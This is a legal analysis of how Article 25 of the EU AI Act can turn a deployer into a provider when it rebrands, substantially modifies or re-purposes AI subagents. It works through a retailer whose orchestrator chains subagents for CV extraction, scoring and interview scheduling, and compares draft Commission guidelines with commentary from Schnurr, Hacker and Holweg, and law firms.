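# When changing a subagent makes a deployer a provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act

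## The law's roles, the three triggers and what a subagent is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires disclosure where people deal with chatbots or deep fakes, and places no specific requirements on most other systems. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, roughly the company that makes a system and offers it under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties.

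Article 25 turns a deployer into a provider when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes such a system, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. This is fairly simple to apply when a company buys one product and rebuilds it, but harder when the company runs an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (its subagents) and combines their results. Companies often adjust these arrangements, for example by rewriting an instruction or connecting a new database, and the people who do so may not think of the change as having legal consequences.

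Suppose a retailer that hires many shop workers has an orchestrator directing three subagents: a general-purpose assistant that can summarise a document or draft an email, a CV-ranking system that its vendor has already assessed as high-risk, and an interview scheduler that looks for free slots in managers' calendars. This example adapts Schnurr (2026), *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, which describes a retailer with a bought CV-ranking system and, separately, companies that use a general-purpose assistant in hiring, but without an orchestrator directing them. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper in June 2026 in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

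### Provider and deployer

The Act's definitions are in Article 3, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the Union in the course of business. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use", so a retailer that builds a hiring tool and runs it only on its own applicants can be a provider even if Article 25 does not apply.

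A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for private use. The Act does not explain "authority", but the Commission does in its guidelines on Article 50 (the transparency rules), published in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, quotes the main passage, which says that a deployer takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, and that this "does not necessarily require technical control". In the firm's own view, a brand that selects the tools or sets their parameters is probably a deployer. The guidelines concern Article 50, but the Act has one definition of deployer, so the word probably means the same in Article 25. On that reading, the retailer is the deployer of the CV-ranking system even if the software runs on the vendor's servers and nobody at the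 retailer has seen its code.

Each role applies to a particular system, so the retailer can be the deployer of both the CV-ranking system and the scheduler while also being the provider of something it has built or altered.

### High-risk systems and the assessed baseline

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is under product-safety law, when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Because Annex III lists uses rather than techniques, the same language model can be part of a high-risk system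 at one company and an unregulated system at another.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system in an Annex III area if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for an assessment that someone else makes. Schnurr points out that how well the provider has reasoned and documented that decision then matters a great deal, because a market surveillance authority that disagrees can reclassify the system under Article 80. The interview scheduler raises no such difficulty as long as it only books times for people a manager has already chosen. In this example, its vendor has not classified it as high-risk.

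A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which concern risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The conformity assessment shows whether the system meets them, and it need not involve an outside body. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A recital to that regulation indicates that, among the Annex III uses, external assessment bodies currently have a part only in biometric systems. The vendor of the CV-ranking system therefore assesses its own product.

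For Article 25, the assessment matters mostly as a baseline for judging later changes, because it records what the system was for and what changes its provider expected. The most important entry is the intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. In Schnurr's example, the vendor has assessed its system for the narrow purpose of ranking candidates against a set competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. If the vendor had written "supports personnel decisions", much more of what the retailer might later do would fall within the intended purpose.

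Use outside the intended purpose does not always amount to a new purpose. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", which seems to cover orchestrators. If an orchestrator occasionally sends the CV-ranking system a document that is not a CV, this is probably foreseeable misuse, which the vendor should have considered in its risk management. A lasting decision by the retailer to rank something else is more likely to be a new purpose.

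The definition also creates a difficulty that careful reading does not resolve. It ties intended purpose to what the provider has written, yet Article 25 covers other parties, including deployers, who modify that purpose. A deployer cannot rewrite the provider's documents, but it can write its own instructions, build its own tool around the system, or announce a new use to its staff. Presumably these are the acts that matter under Article 25. Schnurr reads the Act this way, saying that a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system has modified the system's purpose, even though it has changed nothing in the system technically.

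### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system that meets three conditions. The change must come after the system has gone on the market or into service. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. And it must either affect the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

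The condition about foresight gives the original provider some influence over whether later changes count as substantial modifications. Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad scope spares the vendor's customers later reassessments that a narrow one could require. Suppose the retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for the shortlist and adjust the scoring weights. This may affect applicants considerably, even though no code or training data has changed. Whether it is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor assessed the system across the full range of settings it offers. One would hope it did, since a vendor that offers settings has surely foreseen that customers will change them. But the available settings may go beyond those the vendor tested, and Schnurr leaves the case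 open.

The concept comes from EU product law that predates the Act. Schnurr takes a rule of thumb from the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to that law: a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, so that new protective measures become necessary. This is helpful for machines, whose hazards tend to be physical and countable. For a system that ranks people, the question is whether the ranking has become less accurate, less fair or harder for a human to supervise, and answering it may require testing that the retailer cannot do.

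Under Article 43(4), a system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, whoever makes the change. If the vendor replaces the model inside its CV-ranking system, it may have to assess the system again, but it remains the provider, because the role moves only when someone else makes the change.

### The three triggers

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 lists three circumstances in which any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system and takes on the provider's duties under Article 16.

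| Point | What the company does | The system beforehand | The system afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Puts its name or trademark on the system | High-risk, already on the market or in service | High-risk | The retailer presents the vendor's CV-ranking system under its own brand |
| (b) | Makes a substantial modification to the system | High-risk, already on the market or in service | Still high-risk | The retailer turns the CV-ranking system to judging its own staff for promotion |
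| (c) | Modifies the system's intended purpose | Not classified as high-risk, already on the market or in service | High-risk | The retailer turns the general-purpose assistant into a tool that ranks applicants |

The third column shows which point can apply. Points (a) and (b) apply only if the system is high-risk before the company rebrands or changes it, and point (c) applies only if it is not. The interview scheduler is not high-risk as things stand, so rebranding or rebuilding it, however extensively, cannot bring the retailer under (a) or (b). The CV-ranking system is already high-risk, so it cannot bring the retailer under (c).

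If the retailer gives the CV-ranking system a second high-risk purpose, the change falls under point (b), because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) includes a change to the assessed purpose. Point (c) is the only one that mentions a change of purpose, but it does not cover systems that are already high-risk. The promotion example in the table is close to one of Schnurr's, in which the personnel department starts to use the system on existing employees, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records on which the vendor never trained or validated it, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. Moving from outside applicants to promotion is also a move from one listed use to another, which alone suggests a real change of purpose.

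A smaller change is harder to classify. Suppose the vendor assessed the system for entry-level shop jobs, but the retailer uses it for all its vacancies, including accountants and warehouse managers. It still screens only outside applicants and adds no new data. The use remains within the same entry of Annex III. Schnurr calls such cases ambiguous and asks the Commission for a threshold. There is a good argument from the Act's wording that the purpose has changed, since "intended purpose" includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the vendor named the type of job. But if every widening of a job category created a new provider, a great many employers would become providers without having changed the software.

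Under (b), the vendor of a high-risk system can make room for a second purpose in advance by assessing the system for it, because the definition of substantial modification exempts foreseen changes. There is no comparable exemption under (c), which depends only on whether the new purpose makes the system high-risk under Article 6. A general-purpose assistant has normally had no conformity assessment in which its vendor could have planned for hiring. Schnurr sees the lack of this assessment as the main reason why the rules on modification fit general-purpose systems poorly.

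The three points also differ in wording. Only (a) allows for contracts that allocate the duties differently. Only (c) names general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Point (b) requires that the system remain high-risk after the change. If a company modifies a system so that it is no longer high-risk, for instance by taking it out of hiring altogether, there are no duties for Article 25 to transfer.

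Point (c) also refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", but such a system may still be high-risk. If the vendor of a CV tool has wrongly relied on the exception in Article 6(3), the tool is in fact high-risk, which suggests point (b), but has not been classified that way, which suggests point (c). Schnurr treats the vendor's classification as decisive for (b) until an authority intervenes. A company that buys hiring software would do well to ask how the vendor classified it and why.

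### What a subagent is

The Act defines neither "agent" nor "subagent". In its AI Act FAQ, the European Commission treats an agent as something that can take in input from its environment and act on it, for example by issuing function calls. In a function call, the model produces a structured request, such as one to look up a calendar, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. According to the FAQ, people sometimes use "agentic AI" for more complex setups that combine several agents. This description fits an orchestrator with its subagents.

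In its common form, a subagent is a short configuration with four parts: a name, instructions, a model and a list of permitted tools. The name usually comes with a description that helps the orchestrator decide when to use the subagent. The instructions are ordinary text that the model receives before any task. The model is often the same one that other subagents use. The tools might include searching a folder of applications, reading a calendar or sending an email. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the software opens a fresh session with the chosen model, supplies the instructions and the task, allows only the listed tools, and passes the result back. Two subagents may therefore differ only in a paragraph of text and a few permissions, and an employee can turn one into the other in a minute, without writing code or training a model.

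Other subagents are finished products, such as the retailer's CV-ranking system. The orchestrator sends it a job profile and a batch of CVs through a programming interface and receives a ranked list. The vendor has chosen the model and written any internal instructions, and the retailer sees only inputs, outputs and some settings. The orchestrator can call either kind of subagent in much the same way, but the legal difference is large. The bought product comes with a provider, instructions for use, a stated purpose and, if it is high-risk, a conformity assessment. None of these come with a subagent that the retailer configured itself, such as its "applicant helper". The only outside documents are those for the underlying general-purpose system or model, and they will not mention the retailer's configuration.

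If the retailer writes such a configuration for a high-risk use, it takes on the provider's duties by one of two routes, depending on what it licenses. If it licenses a complete general-purpose system, point (c) of Article 25(1) fits. Schnurr applies that point to a company that sends CVs to such a system with an engineered prompt and gets back a shortlist. If the retailer licenses only a model and builds the rest, point (c) fits badly, because it covers an AI *system* already on the market, and a model alone is not one. But the retailer has then developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use, and if it does so under its own name, the ordinary definition in Article 3(3) makes it a provider. The Act calls someone who integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider". The route mainly affects what help the retailer can demand from its supplier, because the duty to cooperate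 under Article 25(2) arises only when one of the three triggers has been met.

At the start of the example, the retailer has bought the CV-ranking system and the scheduler and uses both as their vendors intend. It has licensed the assistant, a general-purpose system, and written a configuration for it that covers only harmless work such as drafting invitations. The retailer is a deployer of all three. Whether the orchestrator and its subagents together form a further AI system, with its own provider, is a separate question.

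### How the law stands in December 2026

None of this binds the retailer yet. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, were due to apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. They said that technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The Omnibus rewrote the parts of Article 25 on cooperation between companies but left the three triggers in paragraph 1 unchanged.

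Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the application date only if their designs change significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the vendor first sold its CV-ranking system in 2026, the retailer can keep using it after December 2027 under the old conditions, as long as the design stays the same. The Act does not say how "significant changes in their designs" relates to "substantial modification". A recital to the Omnibus links a significant design change to full compliance by "the provider", but does not address the case where a customer made the change.

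The European Commission says in its FAQ that agents are not a separate category under the Act. It considers them covered by the existing definitions of AI system and general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply, but it adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage". This position settles whether an orchestrator can fall under the Act, but not which of its parts counts as the system that someone has modified, which is the more pressing question for Article 25. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that assessment bodies use when they apply for designation.

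The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May 2026. They interpret Article 6, on which point (c) depends, and give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. It also seems not to have published final guidelines on Article 25 or on substantial modification, both of which Schnurr listed in June as work in progress at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. Article 96, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 but sets no date for them, though it does set a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law.

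*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future advice.

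## Several subagents joined into one hiring system

Suppose the retailer now connects its subagents. The general-purpose assistant extracts facts such as past employers, dates and certificates from each CV. A second subagent scores the applicants on those facts. The orchestrator picks the ten with the highest scores and passes their names to the interview scheduler, which writes to offer them times. The store manager may not hear of the applicants until the ten interviews appear in the calendar.

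The scoring subagent could be the vendor's CV-ranking system or one the retailer has built on a language model. The difference matters a good deal for how the retailer becomes a provider, but the first question is what counts as "the AI system". If each subagent is a separate system, only the scorer is clearly high-risk, and a company could divide the work so finely that no part seemed to select anybody. If the orchestrator and its subagents are one system, that system chooses people for interview, and nobody has assessed it.

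### One system or several

The Act's definition of an AI system is little help in deciding whether the pipeline is one system or several. It covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, which fits the scorer, the orchestrator and the whole pipeline equally well. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) argues that an agent is a system rather than a model, because it has an interface, runs in a particular environment and uses outside tools. This is surely right, but it does not settle where one system ends and the next begins.

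The European Commission's draft classification guidelines address that question in paragraph 75 of the part on Annex III. Under the draft, AI systems that form part of a more complex system count as a single system for classification if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". This is meant to stop companies from avoiding high-risk status by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The rule also covers agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

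The retailer's pipeline meets this test easily. The extraction, the scoring and the cut at ten together produce the decision about who gets an interview. The European Commission's recruitment examples of high-risk systems include one that scores applicants' answers and generates a ranking that determines who gets an interview. Requiring the manager to approve the ten names first would make no difference, because paragraph 70 treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system falls under Annex III. Another high-risk example is a matching tool whose rankings recruiters are free to override.

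The word "intended" limits the rule. A general-purpose orchestrator does not become high-risk merely because it could coordinate a hiring process. Hacker and Holweg reach the same conclusion from the wording of Article 25(1)(c), which covers systems that become high-risk through a new purpose. They argue that this rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system that might serve in hiring were already high-risk. In the retailer's case the purpose is clear, because the retailer has instructed the orchestrator in writing to invite the ten best applicants.

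The same orchestrator may also order stock and answer customers' emails, and it is less clear whether the high-risk system includes those functions. Paragraph 75 refers to components configured for a listed use, which suggests that the system includes only the parts involved in hiring. But those parts may be hard to identify if all the retailer's agents share one set of instructions and one memory. The retailer would be wise to run hiring as a separate workflow, with its own instructions, data and logs.

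### The three subagents and the Article 6(3) exemption

The exemption in Article 6(3) is for systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A provider that relies on it must register the system. The European Commission reads these four conditions narrowly because, in its view, an exempt system should not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work or reliability.

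The scorer does not qualify for the exemption on any reading. It evaluates applicants from their personal data, so it profiles them. Apart from the rule on profiling, the European Commission also considers scoring or ranking to be more than a narrow procedural task.

The extractor is a closer case. On its own it would probably be exempt. Recital 53 gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the European Commission exempts a tool that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. In the pipeline, however, the scorer receives only the extractor's output. If the extractor leaves out a part-time job or fails to recognise a foreign certificate, the applicant gets a lower score, and nothing later in the process corrects the mistake.

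Under paragraph 75, modules that would be exempt on their own lose the exemption if the system as a whole influences key aspects of the decision. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep the exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The extractor feeds such outputs, so it loses the exemption.

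The retailer could keep the exemption by separating the extractor from the scorer. If the extractor only filled a database for recruiters, and the scorer worked from the original CVs, the extractor's mistakes would not affect the scores. The extractor would also have to describe candidates without evaluating them. The European Commission accepts a tool that sorts degrees into standard categories, but not one that produces competence profiles on which the shortlist depends. An extractor that writes "strong customer experience" is beginning to evaluate, and a language model instructed to list facts may well add phrases like this. The retailer would therefore have to check the extractor's output as well as its instructions.

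The European Commission lists interview scheduling among its exempt examples. The system in that example handles logistics by comparing calendars, proposing times, sending reminders and recording needs such as sign-language interpretation. The retailer's scheduler runs after the selection, and nothing it produces goes back to the scorer. If a secretary did the same job by hand, the same ten people would get invitations. That comparison seems a reasonable test of "genuinely separable", a term the Commission does not define.

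The answer changes if the scheduler affects who the ten are. Suppose it passes over anyone with no free slot that week and invites the eleventh applicant instead. The scheduler is then selecting applicants partly by availability, which probably disadvantages people who care for children or have a second job.

Paragraph 90 of the draft makes the exemption less certain even for the simple version of the scheduler. In it, the European Commission withdraws the exemption from any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the system influences a decision. Taken literally, this would cover every subagent under an orchestrator, and paragraph 76 would have no effect for agents. This is probably a drafting error, because paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it must mean paragraph 75, which has narrower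 wording. The law firm Freshfields also summarises the rule narrowly, with a limited carve-out for separable components that perform procedural or preparatory functions and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The final guidelines may correct this. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission means to adopt them by the end of 2026.

The draft also doesn't specify how losing an exemption affects the component's vendor. If the product itself lost its exemption, a scheduling company would acquire high-risk duties because one customer had connected its product to a scorer, perhaps without telling the company. It makes more sense to treat the product as still exempt as sold, and the retailer's system containing it as high-risk. Paragraph 75 supports this reading because it concerns the combined configuration.

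### Article 3(3) or Article 25

The draft guidelines do not settle who the provider of the combined system is. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidelines deal only with classification, and that guidance on the resulting obligations is to follow. But somebody has to carry out the conformity assessment, and under the Act the provider determines a system's intended purpose. Here, only the retailer has decided that these subagents should choose interviewees together. The vendors may not know that the pipeline exists.

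The retailer can qualify as a provider directly under the definition in Article 3(3), because choosing the subagents, writing the orchestrator's instructions and setting the cut at ten look like development, even though the retailer has trained no model. Article 25 is not needed, because it concerns a system that someone else has already put on the market or into service, and nobody has done that with the pipeline. If a consultancy built the pipeline to order, the retailer would still be the provider, because it had the pipeline developed. If a software company sold the finished pipeline under its own brand, the software company would be the provider and the retailer a deployer.

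The weak point of this route is the phrase "under its own name or trademark". An internal workflow may have no name, and its screens may show only the vendors' logos, so the retailer could argue that it has put nothing into service under its own name. This argument probably goes too far, because any company could then escape the definition by leaving its internal tools unnamed, even though the Act expressly covers systems for own use. An authority would more likely treat a system that a company builds and runs for itself as bearing that company's name, although the Act does not say this explicitly.

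Article 25 can still apply to the individual parts. If the scorer is the vendor's CV-ranking system, its application depends on whether the retailer has substantially modified that system under point (b). A retailer that sends it complete CVs and uses the ranking according to the instructions has not substantially modified it. But in the pipeline, the system receives the assistant's extracts instead. If the vendor validated it only on complete CVs, it may now be less accurate, although its software is the same. One can argue that changing the input does not change the system, but Schnurr lists additional data sources and "agent scaffolding", the software that turns a model into an agent, among system-level changes that may affect compliance. The retailer might then be the provider of both the modified ranking system and the pipeline, though presumably a single assessment could cover both.

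If the retailer has instead used a prompt to configure its licensed general-purpose assistant to do the scoring, point (c) applies, because the retailer has given an existing system a high-risk purpose.

The hardest case is a scorer that the retailer has built on a model it accesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Schnurr applies point (c) to a recruiting tool that also works through an API, but in that case the company licenses a general-purpose *system*. An API may also give access to a model alone. Recital 97 of the Act lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, and adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

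Hacker and Holweg point out that under the Act only a system, not a model, can be put into service or have a deployer. This confirms that Article 3(3) is the right route for a retailer that licenses only a model. If the API comes with file storage, content filters and ready-made tools, the supplier is probably selling a system, and Schnurr's route fits. The retailer would have to check the contract and the supplier's documentation to find out whether it has bought a model or a system.

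Neither route makes the retailer the provider of the underlying model. Hacker and Holweg read the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models and the legal literature as suggesting that prompting, orchestration and tool calls do not significantly modify a model.

On both routes the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties, and the rules on supplier agreements in Article 25(4) apply. But only the Article 25 route involves an original provider, which must normally cooperate with the retailer. Under Article 3(3), each vendor remains the provider of its own product. The relevant dates can also differ. If the retailer first runs its pipeline in 2028, it puts a new system into service after the high-risk rules begin to apply to hiring, even if the vendor first sold the CV-ranking system in 2026.

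An employer that only connects a bought ranking system to a bought calendar tool probably remains a deployer. Many employers will do this, and it would be odd if each became the provider of a new high-risk system. Paragraph 75 exists to prevent avoidance, and such an employer avoids nothing, because the vendor has already assessed the ranking system as high-risk and the calendar tool is separable. The retailer differs because it has added an extraction step that shapes the scores and an automatic cut that no vendor has assessed. In cases between these two, it will often be hard to tell whether a company has built something new or only connected what it bought.

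Arbitral institutions share this difficulty with employers. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen of them wrote to the Commission on 23 July 2026, the last day of the extended consultation, to warn that the draft could place duties on the wrong actors. In arbitration, it is unclear whether those duties would fall on the institution that administers a case or the tribunal that decides it.

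### When one part changes and another gets worse

Once the systems are connected, a change to one can affect the others. Schnurr illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that has bought four high-risk systems from different vendors and linked them through its clinical information system:

- System A estimates, before an operation, a patient's risk of major complications or of death within 30 days.
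- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors vital signs on the ward. Its alarm threshold depends on A's rating, tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones, so that staff do not get too many alarms.
- System D supports decisions on beds and discharge, partly on the basis of C's output.

Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. The provider of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The provider had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. For example, A might now place a patient it used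 to rate as high-risk in a lower class, so that C applies a looser threshold and raises the alarm later.

It is hard to identify the modification because none of the candidates fits the definition in Article 3(23). System A changed in a way its provider had planned. System C has become less reliable, but no one has changed it. The combined risk of the four systems has changed, but no one ever assessed them together, so there is no baseline. Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines does not directly help the hospital either, because it leads to classification under Article 6(2) and Annex III, whereas medical devices normally come under Article 6(1) and Annex I.

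The retailer's pipeline does fall under Annex III, and treating it as one system helps here. Suppose the assistant's vendor updates its model, and the new version leaves out jobs that lasted less than three months. Students and seasonal workers now get lower scores, although neither the retailer nor the scorer's vendor has changed anything. If the retailer is the provider of the pipeline, the update is a change to the retailer's own system, and the result can be compared with the assessment of the whole pipeline. An unforeseen change that affects compliance would require a new assessment.

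The more natural reading of Article 25 is that the assistant's vendor has changed its own product, while the retailer is responsible for what the change does to its pipeline. Read literally, however, point (b) could make the vendor the provider of a hiring system it has never heard of, because that point covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the vendor's update has modified the retailer's pipeline. That is very unlikely to be the intention. Schnurr asks the AI Office to explain how to locate a modification, and how to divide responsibility, when a system is high-risk only because of how several systems work together.

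The retailer must first find out about the update. Schnurr notes that the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should notify each other of changes. If the vendor allows it, the retailer could lock the model version by contract. It could also run a set of test CVs through the whole pipeline after every update, which would show a shift in the scores even if each subagent still passed its own tests.

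### Oversight of the orchestrator

Hacker and Holweg argue more broadly that, because of the way agents interact, oversight should shift to the "orchestration layer", the software that divides up the work and coordinates the agents. An orchestrator may choose which agent gets which task, maintain a shared memory, resolve contradictions between agents and retry failed tasks. An error at this level can spread through the whole network more easily than an error in one subagent. They also argue that testing components separately is not enough, and that companies should test agents in the setting where they will work.

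The retailer's pipeline shows why this is plausible. Hacker and Holweg's list of tasks includes sending simpler work to a cheaper model. If the retailer's orchestrator did this with short CVs, two applicants for the same job could receive scores from different models. Each model might be acceptable on its own, but their scores might not be comparable, and the cut at ten would treat them as if they were. Someone who examined only the subagents would miss the problem.

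The draft guidelines partly support the argument. If the combined configuration is one high-risk system, its conformity assessment has to cover the orchestrator's routing rules and the cut at ten. But the European Commission gives the orchestrator no special status, and whether it is high-risk depends on its purpose. An orchestrator that directs fifty agents to order stock is not high-risk, however far an error might spread.

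Hacker and Holweg largely accept this. They too tie risk to the context of use. They discuss a new legal category for widely used general-purpose agents but see no urgent need for one. Their main reasons are that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates, and that other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, cover part of the rest. In their abstract, they call for a "fundamental shift" towards the orchestration layer, but their closest proposal is a more modest requirement to schedule human oversight of autonomous agents in high-risk settings, with minimum review intervals and written records.

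They would attach this schedule to the duties of deployers in Article 26. That works if a provider has already designed the system for human oversight, as Article 14 requires. Only the retailer could have done this for the pipeline. If the retailer counted only as a deployer of separate products, it would have to follow the instructions for the CV-ranking system, but these would not cover the extraction step, the routing or the cut at ten. No one would have a duty to design oversight for those parts. This is probably the best practical argument for treating the pipeline as one system with the retailer as its provider.

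## Prompting a general-purpose subagent to rank job applicants

Suppose that instead of using the vendor's CV-ranking system, the retailer adds a paragraph to the orchestrator's instructions. When applications arrive for a vacancy, the orchestrator must now send the CVs and the job description to the general-purpose assistant, have it rate each applicant from one to ten with a short reason, and return a ranked list. The retailer licensed this assistant to summarise documents and draft emails. The assistant's code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are unchanged, and its provider may never learn of the new paragraph. Even so, adding the paragraph can make the retailer the provider of a high-risk AI system under Article 25(1)(c).

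### Why point (c) can apply without a technical change

The assistant meets two conditions of point (c) because it is on sale and its provider has not classified it as high-risk. The remaining conditions are that ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose and that the retailer's paragraph modifies the assistant's purpose.

Ranking job applicants is almost certainly a high-risk purpose. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission interprets "evaluate" to include any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential that appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job. A rating from one to ten clearly qualifies. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because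 rating people from their CVs is profiling.

The closest comparison for modifying the purpose is a recruiting tool that Schnurr places under point (c) because of its new purpose rather than any technical change. Like the retailer's subagent, that tool returns a ranked list with a reason for each candidate. The retailer wrote a one-paragraph prompt instead of building a tool, but this should make no difference in principle if purpose is what matters. A finished tool is, however, better evidence that a company has settled on a purpose.

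If the system were already high-risk, a new prompt would come under point (b), and one would have to compare the prompt with what the vendor assessed. The general-purpose assistant has no such assessment, so the argument depends entirely on what "modify the intended purpose" means.

### How a deployer can modify a purpose that the provider sets

The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written, so the retailer's paragraph does not seem to change it. Read literally, the definition means that the retailer can use the assistant within or outside its purpose, but can never modify that purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines give this reading some support. The Commission equates "intended to be used" in Annex III with the purpose as the provider defines it, and expects the provider to assess that purpose before the system goes on the market.

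However, the literal reading cannot be right for Article 25, because point (c) would then never apply to deployers, whom the article expressly names. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also depends on an intended purpose, but White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) points out that the definition does not explain whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines that intention.

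DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues the opposite: the user of a general-purpose system decides what to use it for, and therefore defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". This reading easily explains how point (c) can apply to the retailer. But if whatever a user does with a system becomes its intended purpose, no user can ever act outside that purpose, and the Act would not need a concept of misuse. The European Commission insists in its draft on distinguishing intended purpose from misuse, because misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose.

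On a third reading, a deployer modifies the purpose when, like a provider, it sets out for others what the system is for. A standing instruction would then count as a new purpose, while a one-off request would be only use, or misuse if the provider had ruled it out. Several parts of the Act support this reading. A standing instruction is the closest thing a deployer has to the documents in which a provider states the purpose. The definition of "putting into service" covers supply for own use "for its intended purpose", which assumes that a company can have an intended purpose for a system it runs only for itself. The word "modify" also suggests a lasting change, and a single question about an applicant leaves the assistant unchanged for the next employee who opens it.

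This reading has weaknesses too. Article 25 does not say that a new purpose must last for any length of time, and losing a job because of a single question harms an applicant as much as losing it because of a standing instruction. A company could also try to avoid the rule by writing nothing down and having its staff type the same request every morning, so an established practice must count too, even if it is unwritten. Even so, this reading seems the best of the three, because it is the only one under which both point (c) and the definition of misuse have an effect.

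Schnurr has asked the Commission for guidance on systems that gradually come to support high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff, without anyone having decided that they should. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three triggers may apply.

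### From one question to an automated pipeline

A store manager with five CVs might ask a general-purpose assistant which applicant looks strongest. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a January 2025 article from CEE Legal Matters, presents a more troubling hypothetical in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but a customer's employee does so anyway. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rules a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it. Management might learn of the practice only after a rejected applicant uses data protection law to request the personal data behind the decision.

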